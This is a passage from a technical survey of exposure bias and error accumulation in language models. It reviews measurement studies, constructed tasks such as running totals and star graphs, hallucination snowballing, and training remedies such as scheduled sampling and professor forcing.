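However, the model mainly recovers the ability to write normal text. In one sample, the prompt introduces Frank Headlam, an air vice-marshal. After 100 tokens of its own text, the model makes Headlam chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and has him flying Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The continuation of the real prefix is hardly more reliable, because the model invents things there too. It has Headlam commanding a squadron in February 1942 that had just withdrawn from France, which had fallen in 1940.

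As a control, He and colleagues also tested two decoders trained as generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce text that a second network cannot tell from real text. ScratchGAN, which uses no teacher forcing, mostly had ratios below 1, meaning it did better with its own prefixes than with real ones. RankGAN, which starts from a teacher-forced model, stayed slightly above 1 but below the purely teacher-forced decoder. So the training method seems to affect the gap. But a low ratio doesn't show that a model generates good text. ScratchGAN's developers acknowledge that it generates worse text overall than a teacher-forced model, and a model that ignored the prefix when picking each word would have a ratio of exactly 1.

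There is also an argument that teacher forcing should rarely produce a large gap. Suppose that the strings AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common, and that a model starts with A 90% of the time. Its next-letter distribution is off by 0.4 after A and exact after B. The average error is then 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after the model's own, a ratio of 1.8. He et al. doubt that such a model is likely, because a model that predicts so well after B has probably seen B often, so it should also have learned to start with B more often. This is persuasive for common prefixes. It gives little reason to expect a small gap after prefixes that are individually rare but, as the previous section showed, can turn up in most long samples.

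### An excess of 25 to 70 percent

Arora and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages from the same Wikipedia collection. The model then continued each passage up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model trained further on that collection as a stand-in for the oracle.

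At each step they measured the KL divergence of the small model's prediction from the oracle's, once on reference prefixes and once on the model's own. They plotted the excess accumulated error and *R*/ε, which is the total error on the model's own prefixes divided by the average error per token on reference prefixes. This ratio equals the length *l* if the model predicts no worse on its own prefixes than on reference ones. The ratio grew faster than the length, in a curve they describe as near-quadratic, while the excess error, as a percentage, rose almost linearly.

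The curve resembles the *T*² bound only in shape, although they took the result as confirmation of the theory. At 500 tokens the bound allows an excess of 49,900%, but the measured values are far closer to the lower bound of zero and depend heavily on the decoding method.

| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
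| Beam search, 5 sequences | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Sampling from the smallest set holding 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

(Alongside the growth curves, Arora and colleagues give a higher figure for greedy decoding, over 70%.)

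Greedy decoding and beam search do worst on both error and repetition. Given a passage about a ship trapped by the Union blockade of Savannah, the greedy decoder generated a sentence about the British and the Americans having broken the blockade on 23 December, then kept repeating it. Sampling avoided the loop, and Arora and colleagues suggest that occasional less likely choices keep the prefix from drifting too far from real text.

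The decoding method doesn't alter the error on reference prefixes, so they argue that model training cannot be responsible for the degenerate text. They attribute the better text from sampling to lower exposure bias. That goes too far, because always choosing the likeliest token gives prefixes unlike real text even if the model is perfect, so part of the excess under greedy decoding comes from the decoding rule. The excess under ordinary sampling, 39%, is the fairest estimate of the excess caused by the model's own imperfections.

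A lower excess also does not make a text more accurate. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gave the lowest excess, but the continuation of the Savannah passage at that temperature described General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

The oracle is another weak point because it is also a teacher-forced language model, so its predictions after a badly garbled prefix may be poor too. If both models fall into the same loop, the divergence between them could be small even though the text is terrible. If the oracle's predictions are erratic after such a prefix, the measured error could be large even though no sensible continuation exists.

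Perplexity depends only on reference prefixes, so it does not measure these effects. Arora and colleagues compared its logarithm with their error measures at different lengths. Its correlation with the error per token on reference prefixes was 0.9997, as expected, because the two differ in principle only by a constant. Its correlation with the error per token on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40.

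### Why the two studies disagree

The consistency ratio of He and colleagues and the excess of Arora and colleagues are closely related. Both compare a model's distance from an oracle on two kinds of prefix, and a ratio of 1.02 amounts to an excess of 2% at one position. The gap between their results therefore needs explaining, since He and colleagues found 1 to 3% and Arora and colleagues found 39% with the same kind of sampling.

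Length probably accounts for much of the difference. He and colleagues tested prefixes of up to 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues let the model write several hundred. If the average excess rises in a straight line from zero to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 5% over the first 60 tokens, and the excess at the 60th token alone would be about 9%. That 9% is still several times what He and colleagues measured, and they saw no upward trend.

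The choice of distance also matters. Suppose the oracle gives 10% probability to a group of tokens and the model gives them 1%. The total variation distance is 0.09 and the KL divergence is 0.14. If the model's probability for the group then drops to 0.01%, the total variation distance rises only to 0.10, but the KL divergence rises to 0.60. KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to tokens that are plausible under the oracle, as a decoder stuck in a loop does. The better measure depends on the use. Total variation is closer to the chance of a visible mistake in a single sampled token, whereas KL divergence shows how badly the model would predict the right continuation.

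Any ratio also depends on the baseline error. The 4-layer model was a poor copy of its oracle, with a perplexity of 84 on real text against the oracle's 24. Even on the oracle's own text, it misplaced about 30% of the probability at each step. When the baseline is this high, a given amount of extra error raises the ratio only slightly.

Finally, the studies count different things as errors. Most of He and colleagues' scores and ratings measure whether a short continuation reads like normal text. Arora and colleagues count every departure from the oracle's prediction, whether or not a reader would notice. Neither group applied the other's measure to its own model, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. Their results suggest that exposure bias does little harm in passages of about 100 sampled tokens but can do substantial harm over several hundred, especially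 with greedy decoding or beam search.

### Translation in an unfamiliar domain

Both studies used open-ended text, where almost any topic is acceptable. In translation, the source sentence should keep the output on topic, so Schmidt expected exposure bias to matter less. Wang and Sennrich (2020) argued in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* that this protection weakens when the source comes from a different domain than the training data, such as legal text given to a model trained on medical leaflets.

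Translation models often hallucinate when the source text is unlike their training data, producing fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. Wang and Sennrich attributed this partly to exposure bias. They argued that the decoder gets less guidance from an unfamiliar source and relies more on the words it has already written, so an early mistake can determine the rest of the translation. They found that minimum risk training, which scores whole translations sampled from the model, reduced hallucinations. They also linked exposure bias to the tendency of translations to get worse when beam search considers more candidates. On their account, reducing exposure bias can be useful even if it doesn't improve translations of familiar text.

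This would help explain why tests on familiar text find so little. But the evidence comes from comparing training methods, not from swapping prefixes. Minimum risk training changes the objective as well as the source of the prefixes, so its benefit could come from either. Arora and colleagues object that the study doesn't analyse exposure bias formally or tie it directly to the failure to generalise. The diagnosis is plausible, but less certain than the finding that hallucinations became rarer.

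### Measurements from 2026

The models in these studies are small and old by current standards, so the exact percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models. More recent measurements come mostly from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" that also serves as the oracle.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* applies this to models that answer questions about images. The teachers have 7 to 8 billion parameters and the students roughly 1 to 2 billion. On 1,000 examples set aside from the training data, each with a response of more than 100 tokens, the student's accumulated divergence from the teacher grew faster over the response with its own prefixes than with reference ones.

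The gap can widen without errors compounding. If the error per token is 30% higher on the student's own prefixes than on reference ones, the gap after 100 tokens is twice the gap after 50, even though the error per token hasn't grown. The percentages suggest that this is roughly what happened. With ordinary training and with standard distillation, the excess accumulated error rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%, whereas in GPT-2 it rose almost linearly. The levelling off fits a decoder that keeps making mistakes but recovers from them. The image may help it recover, since it stays available throughout the response.

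For this second measurement, the baseline prefixes came from the teacher instead of the dataset. Otherwise, differences in style between the dataset and the teacher could have caused some of the gap.

A training method that also covers tokens sampled from the student kept the excess between −10% and 10%. A negative value means the student follows the teacher more closely on its own prefixes than on the teacher's. The method removed most of a 30% excess, but correct answers increased only modestly, with the average score on six benchmarks rising from 65.0 to 66.4. Part of that gain may come from the additional guidance the student received from the teacher.

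*DistillLens* reports a lower excess than standard distillation for a student that never trained on its own output. The method trains the student to imitate the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. In the main comparison, the teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and the student had 120 million. If a richer training signal on fixed texts can reduce exposure bias, training on the model's own prefixes isn't the only remedy, which supports Schmidt's view that the problem is one of generalisation.

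The error on reference prefixes is the denominator in these percentages, so the excess also falls if a model gets worse on reference prefixes while its error on its own prefixes stays the same. A lower percentage is an improvement only if the total error falls too. There is some independent evidence that this student is better, since its answers overlapped more with reference answers, with an average score of 21.1 against 17.2 for standard distillation.

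The developers of the retrieval model *S2LMR* swapped the prefixes during training rather than in use, training one version on its own picks and another on correct passages. On 100 test questions, each with 400,000 candidate passages, the version trained on its own picks scored a wrong passage at least as high as the right one in 12% of cases, compared with 4% for the version trained on correct passages. With only 100 candidates, the version trained on its own picks failed at the first step 0.4% of the time.

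These failures occurred at the first step, when the model has only the question and has not yet picked a passage, so a mismatch between reference prefixes and the model's own can't have caused them. More likely, training on wrong picks gave a noisy signal that weakened the encoder, which the model uses at every step. After a wrong pick, the next "correct" passage may no longer be a sensible choice, but training still rewards it. Exposing a model to its own mistakes therefore helps only if the training target still makes sense after them.

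## Constructed tasks where the right answer is known

The studies by He et al. and Arora et al. evaluated ordinary text, so they had to use another language model in place of a known correct continuation. Artificial tasks avoid this problem. If the task is to keep a running total, for example, a program can mark each step right or wrong, whatever came before it. Researchers can also insert mistakes into the prefix at any rate they choose and leave everything else unchanged.

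### A running total with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. In the main tests, open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

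All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give the same result, so this doesn't show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Better evidence for that is that accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake isn't counted twice.

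To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the planted error rate increased.

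Reasoning before each answer made a much bigger difference. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. They also suggest that the model may work out each turn more independently because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that these models worked around the flawed prefix more than they learned to continue it well.

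Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking it to recheck its previous total helped only in the early turns, before the extra text filled its context. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but only because the task needs so little of its history. In programming, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small models shown their own failed program tend to reproduce it. Having the model explain the failure first weakened this tendency, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 6.1 points lower than when it started again without seeing the failed attempt.

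Self-conditioning resembles exposure bias in that quality drops when the prefix contains mistakes, but it can happen even when the prefix is familiar. If half the sums in a training text are wrong, the next one is more likely than usual to be wrong too, because the text is probably the work of a careless pupil. A model that has learned this will give a worse answer after such mistakes because it predicts such texts well. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they relate the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If they are right, a better fit to ordinary text would make the first mistake rarer without making the model better at recovering from it.

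A planted mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. With its history unedited, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count on one line of the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and hadn't corrected it 20 steps later. When every message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Under the scoring rule for the running total, the later counts without a reminder would all be correct, since each is one more than the last. So this experiment doesn't replicate self-conditioning, which is a rise in the rate of new errors.

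### Star graphs and the first step

In the running total, the model starts out knowing how to do each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, constructed a task where teacher forcing prevents the model from learning one of the steps at all. The model has to find a path through a star graph, which consists of a centre with several arms. Here is a small invented example, with connections in random order:

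6→2, 4→7, 1→8, 4→3, 7→1, 3→6. Start at 4, finish at 2.

The answer is 4, 3, 6, 2. It is easy to find backwards because only one connection leads into 2 and only one into 6. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it needs to trace the whole arm back before it can write the 3.

| Reference prefix | Correct next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Trace the arm back from 2 |
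| 4, 3 | 6 | Look up the connection that starts at 3 |
| 4, 3, 6 | 2 | Look up the connection that starts at 6 |

During training, the reference prefix reveals the difficult choice. Once the prefix includes the 3, the model can find every later node with a simple lookup and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

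The model quickly learns the lookup, and after that only the first choice produces a substantial loss. To make that choice correctly, the model must learn to chain several backward lookups, and its prediction stays at chance until all of them are right. If there were 10 candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 would work, and a partly correct combination would predict no better than a wrong one. The later nodes could have helped, since each marks one stage of the backward route, but the model has already found an easier way to predict them. As a control, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a model to predict only the first node, and it also stayed at chance, which supports this account.

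Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right. Path length includes the centre.

| Arms | Path length | Random choice of arm | Teacher forcing | No reference prefix | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
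| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The teacher-forced model chose an arm at random and then followed it almost perfectly, except on graphs with 20 arms, where it struggled to fit even the training data. The random choice is hard to see in average accuracy per token. With two arms and a path of 20 nodes, a model that guesses the first step and gets the others right is about 97% accurate per token on reference prefixes, yet half of its paths end in the wrong place.

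This failure is an ordinary per-step error rather than exposure bias, because the prefix before the first choice is the same in training and in use. Errors don't build up afterwards either. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer remained highly accurate even on paths of 40 nodes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists exposure bias as a further problem that follows from the unlearned step, because a wrong first token can set off a cascade of errors. In most of these star graphs, though, the steps after a wrong first choice almost always continue it correctly.

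Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can help a model that makes mistakes while carrying out a plan, but not one that never learned to plan. In these graphs, a program could sample paths until one reached the goal, which would take about as many attempts as there are arms. This would be impractical if there were thousands of possible first steps or no efficient way to check the result.

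#### Training without the reference prefix

The fix, "teacherless" training, replaces every node of the reference prefix with a meaningless placeholder, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The model sees the same placeholders when generating, so it never reads its own output either. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards, but it failed completely on the longest paths and on graphs with 20 arms. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded only on the easiest graphs, and Mamba, a recurrent model, succeeded on none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task* (2024) also notes that the method didn't work consistently, but accepts it as further evidence against teacher forcing.

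Models trained with teacher forcing succeeded almost everywhere when they wrote the path backwards, because no step then requires looking ahead. So the failure comes from combining reference prefixes with an order that puts the hardest decision first. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, since a transformer can represent the solution but training on the next-token objective doesn't find it, even with plenty of data.

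Later attempts mostly train the model to predict more than the next token, with conflicting results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested graphs with five arms and a path length of five. Predicting several tokens at once failed, and only training the model to predict the order in which tokens will appear gave perfect accuracy. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting just two tokens ahead teaches a model to trace the path backwards, and finds the same mechanism in a larger model on five-arm graphs. Small differences in set-up evidently matter a lot. Multi-token objectives may also have a drawback, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several made models worse at predicting the next token.

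### Wrong answers and the explanations that follow

Yes-or-no questions can also put the hardest decision first. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 such questions, 500 each on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time.

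The models gave false explanations for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the false claims in new conversations, for example whether 13 divides 9677, ChatGPT identified the claim as false in 67% of cases and GPT-4 in 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them after an earlier error but can identify them as false when asked separately.

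A weakness of the prime number test is that a general tendency to say "no" would produce both the mistake and the apparent recognition of it, because "no" was the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up. That tendency wouldn't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the original mistake was "yes".

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, which is strong evidence that the main problem was having to answer before doing the work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the snowballing to exposure bias, but the initial wrong answer can't be exposure bias, since it comes before the model has generated any other text. The false explanation fits the definition better, but people who write that a number isn't prime usually go on to give its factors, so the model may be continuing the text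 in a typical way, as with the careless pupil's sums.

A model may argue for a wrong answer even when that answer is not in the prefix. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to push it towards a different answer before it writes anything. In a puzzle about golfers, the model correctly repeated that Mel finished above Ada, then concluded that Ada finished above Mel, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. Some explanations that seem to follow from an earlier sentence may therefore come from a leaning towards an answer that existed before the model wrote that sentence.

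Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers, using an AI system with web search to check each claim. When Qwen3 models answered without extended reasoning, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two rates rose from 1.08 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%.

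Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the ratio is a poor basis for calling them less reliable. The smallest model's ratio can't exceed 1.35 because its base rate is already 74%. The figures imply that after an unsupported claim, the next one is unsupported about 80% of the time for the smallest model and 50% for the largest of these, so the larger model does better in both situations. Errors also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduces this problem by comparing only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can still vary within an answer, which may be well supported on a chemist's career and poorly supported on the chemist's family.

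An intervention gives some causal evidence. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside a weaker one and, at tokens where the two disagreed sharply, made the weaker model less likely to choose the candidates with the most unusual disagreement. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. The false claim stayed in the prefix, so it evidently didn't make further unsupported claims inevitable. But the adjustment relies on the stronger model's probabilities, and the experiment doesn't show how much the prefix contributed to the later unsupported claims in the original answers.

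### Earlier judgements as input

In the tasks so far, the model's earlier words are part of the answer it is writing. Earlier output can also distort how a model interprets new evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, studied systems that label the emotion in each short stretch of speech and include the previous label in the next prompt. For each of 120 clips covering six emotions, they supplied each of the six possible previous labels in turn, without changing the audio. Accuracy was 72.5% with no label and 30.4% with one. The model adopted a wrong label 71% of the time, although this varied from 5% to 98% depending on the emotion.

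Five out of six planted labels were wrong, far more than a reasonably accurate system would produce, so the drop exaggerates the usual harm. In full sequences, though, feeding back the model's own labels still lowered performance by up to 49 percentage points. Seven of the ten prompts tested included an instruction to ignore the label, but with every prompt the model still adopted at least 59.7% of the wrong labels.

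Removing the history altogether would also lose something. On unclear clips, a *correct* previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 points. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model judge the audio without the label and bring in the history afterwards:

$$p_t(y) \propto q_t(y)\,\bar{p}_t(y)$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability of emotion *y* from the current audio alone, which earlier estimates can no longer affect, and $\bar{p}_t(y)$ is a forecast based on the previous estimate. Suppose there are only two emotions, the last estimate was 90% anger, and emotions persist from one clip to the next 80% of the time. The forecast for anger is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the new audio alone gives only a 20% chance of anger, the combined estimate is 42%, and the label changes.

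A fuller version of this method was the most accurate in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it needed no retraining. It requires evidence that the model can assess separately at each step, such as audio clips. A verbalizer lacks such evidence, because after writing "recipe" it has only the same activation to use for its next word.

### From puzzles to open-ended text

Mistakes are unusually damaging in constructed tasks. Each running total depends on the one before, and a model that takes the wrong arm of a star graph cannot get back. Models recover more often in tasks that leave them more freedom. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes planting errors partway through a model's written reasoning and letting it continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining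 28% when a language model classified the outcomes, and in 43% when they were classified by simple rules.

The position of a planted error can matter as much as its content. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took correct solutions that a small model had written and attached a wrong final answer. The model followed that answer 69% of the time. This test measures how much the model relies on a line that looks like a conclusion, not whether it can recover from a faulty step.

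Models working as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, also often recover from errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), they recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type as an earlier one. Practice may not explain the difference, since some types of error may be easier to fix. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, because it is often unclear whether a step was wrong.

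That uncertainty is even greater in open-ended text. After getting a date wrong, a model writing a biography can move on to the next decade, where many different sentences would be acceptable. Rates from constructed tasks therefore can't be applied to open-ended text, and the repeated format of those tasks may encourage a model to copy the pattern of past mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels with teacher forcing would be unable to set up plot twists, because the backstory in the reference prefix makes the resolution easy to predict. They haven't tested this, and say it is unclear whether the failure they describe occurs in everyday text generation.

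## Trials of training on the model's own prefixes

If a decoder does badly because it was never trained on its own prefixes, training it on them should help. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this since 2015, and most report better scores. But a better score is evidence of exposure bias only if the models compared had the same data, supervision and amount of computation, and differed only in whether their training prefixes came from the data or from the model. Few trials meet this standard. The methods also differ in what they use in place of an expert who could continue any prefix.

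### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling keeps the reference text as the target and changes only the prefix. The model predicts the first reference token, with the usual loss of −log *p*. The token then added to the prefix is the reference token with probability *r*, and otherwise one that the model picks from its own prediction. The model predicts the second reference token from this prefix, and so on to the end. The method is the same as teacher forcing when *r* = 1, and when *r* = 0 every prefix is the model's own, as it is when the model generates text.

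An untrained model writes gibberish, so *r* usually starts near 1 and declines. Bengio and colleagues gave three schedules for its value at training step *i*:

$$\text{linear:}\quad r_i = \max(r_{\min},\; k - ci)$$

$$\text{exponential:}\quad r_i = k^i \quad (k < 1)$$

$$\text{inverse sigmoid:}\quad r_i = \frac{k}{k + \exp(i/k)} \quad (k \ge 1)$$

The constants *k* and *c* set the speed of the decline. The inverse sigmoid stays high at first and then drops steeply. With *k* = 1,000, *r* is 0.87 after 5,000 steps and 0.04 after 10,000.

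The experiments tested the method on recurrent networks in three tasks: captioning photographs, parsing sentences into grammatical trees, and labelling the speech sound in each short frame of a recording. In the table, higher scores are better except for speech errors. CIDEr, like BLEU, measures overlap with reference captions.

| Training | Captions, BLEU | Captions, CIDEr | Parsing, F1 | Speech, frames wrong |
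|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 34.5% |
| Random words instead of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 | – | – |
| Only the model's own tokens | 11.2 | 49.7 | often invalid trees | 35.8% |

A captioning system trained this way also won a 2015 competition. But some of the benefit came from noise, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. In the row for random words, replacing reference words with words drawn at random from the vocabulary produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU and half of the gain in CIDEr, although such prefixes look nothing like the model's own. The parser had only 40,000 training sentences, and Bengio and colleagues say they can't tell whether sampling helped it by reducing overfitting or by reducing the mismatch between training and use.

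The speech result looks more like exposure bias. The teacher-forced model got 15% of frames wrong on the validation set with reference labels as its prefix, and 46% wrong on the test set with its own labels. Neighbouring frames usually share a label, so Bengio and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the previous label and underused the audio. The reference prefix revealed most of the answer, much as it did in the star graphs. A model trained only on its own labels had no such shortcut, and it got about 35% of frames wrong with either kind of prefix.

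### When the target no longer fits

Suppose the reference translation is "The train leaves at nine" and the model starts with "At", as in "At nine the train leaves". Scheduled sampling still uses the second reference word, "train", as the next target, so it trains the model to write "At train". *Professor Forcing* points out that the problem is worse when the model writes several tokens in a row. Bengio and colleagues kept these runs short by choosing at random, separately for each token, whether to feed the model the reference token or its own. When they chose once per text instead, captioning was as poor as when they fed the model no reference tokens.

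Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the trouble doesn't go away with more data. Take texts of two words, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with true distribution *P* and model distribution *Q*. With unlimited data and a fixed *r*, scheduled sampling minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1}] + r\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2|z}\|Q_{x_2|z}] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2|z}]$$

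The first two terms reward correct predictions. In the third, the prefix contains the model's own word *z*, but the target still comes from a reference text whose first word may be different. The target's distribution is therefore $P_{x_2}$, the overall frequency of second words, whatever *z* is.

Suppose that half of all texts are "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles", and that the model has learned to start with "New" half the time. If *r* = 0, the training target after the model's own "New" is "York" half the time and "Angeles" the other half, so the best possible model writes "New Angeles" as often as "New York". If *r* = 0.5, half of the "New" prefixes come from a reference text and are always followed by "York", while the rest are followed by either word equally often. The best possible model then writes "York" 75% of the time and "Angeles" 25% of the time after "New", and a quarter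 of all its output is wrong, whereas a model trained with teacher forcing would learn both names perfectly.

As *r* approaches zero, the optimal model ignores earlier words and learns only which words are common at each position. Such a model may well recover from mistakes, because its predictions no longer depend on them. Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling had worked in practice because training stopped before it reached this optimum.

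The example has no input, and an input makes the flaw less damaging. If the model is translating a sentence about Los Angeles, the second reference word will be "Angeles" whatever the prefix contains, so the model can learn to take it from the source. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, found this shift in practice. They traced each prediction back through the network to estimate how much the source and the prefix had contributed. As a translation grew longer, teacher-forced models relied less and less on the source, and the decline was smaller after scheduled sampling. They consider this an advantage, since the source stays correct even when the prefix doesn't. (The same might hold for an activation verbalizer, whose input also stays fixed while it writes.)

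But scheduled sampling also made predictions worse when the model was given correct prefixes. On German–English translation, it raised a transformer's BLEU score from 34.1 to 34.7 when the model ran on its own prefixes, but lowered the score with reference prefixes from 36.0 to 29.8. The model now did better with its own prefixes than with correct ones, mostly because its predictions on correct ones had got worse. Korakakis and Vlachos limited the damage by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most on reference prefixes, and the score on the model's own prefixes rose to 35.2.

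### Scheduled sampling in transformers

*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* uses two passes to keep a transformer's training parallel. In the first, the model predicts every token from the reference prefix. The method then replaces some reference tokens with these predictions, and the second pass computes the loss on the mixed text. Training ran at 35 steps a second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 0.13 for the original token-by-token method. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes the two-pass approach as widely adopted. Later variants, such as *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), mainly change the probability of replacing a token.

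The shortcut makes training less like free-running generation because each replacement is predicted from a correct prefix. The model therefore trains on scattered errors but never on a passage it wrote by itself. Additional passes bring the mixed text closer to free-running generation, and the paper proves that the two are identical if the method replaces every token and makes as many passes as there are tokens. In a dialogue test with half of the tokens replaced, however, the average BLEU score was 14.55 with both one pass and ten. More passes should have helped if errors that build on each other were the main problem.

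The benefits varied by task. The paper claims a gain of 1.6 BLEU in dialogue, but its averages over five runs show at most 0.6. Image generation was clearly better than with teacher forcing when the model's guesses replaced half of the tokens, but worse when they replaced a tenth. On summaries, a 60-million-parameter model gained 1.9 points on an overlap score with greedy decoding and 0.5 with beam search. A 210-million-parameter model, which also wrote longer texts, gained 0.2 with greedy decoding and lost 0.6 with beam search.

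The comparison on English–German translation was unusually fair because each model trained on the same data for 500,000 steps. Scheduled sampling scored 28.6 and teacher forcing 28.7. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* suggests that translations may be too short for the method to help. That can't be the full explanation, because Korakakis and Vlachos gained 0.7 points on the same language pair, though from a lower baseline of 27.3.

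### Professor forcing

*Professor Forcing* avoids the unsuitable target by not using one after the model's own prefix. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell whether a decoder is running on a reference prefix or its own. The discriminator looks at the decoder's internal states over a whole sequence, and optionally at its predictions. The decoder has two goals: to predict the reference text as usual, and to make its free-running states look teacher-forced. If *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence of states *b* came from a reference prefix, the decoder minimizes

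$$-\log p(y_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \log D(b_{\text{free}})$$

A decoder that matched the true distribution exactly would meet both goals, so the method doesn't have the flaw that Huszár found. But it is delicate to train. The discriminator isn't used to update the decoder while its accuracy is below 75%, and it isn't updated itself when its accuracy exceeds 99%. On character-level text, training took three times as long as teacher forcing.

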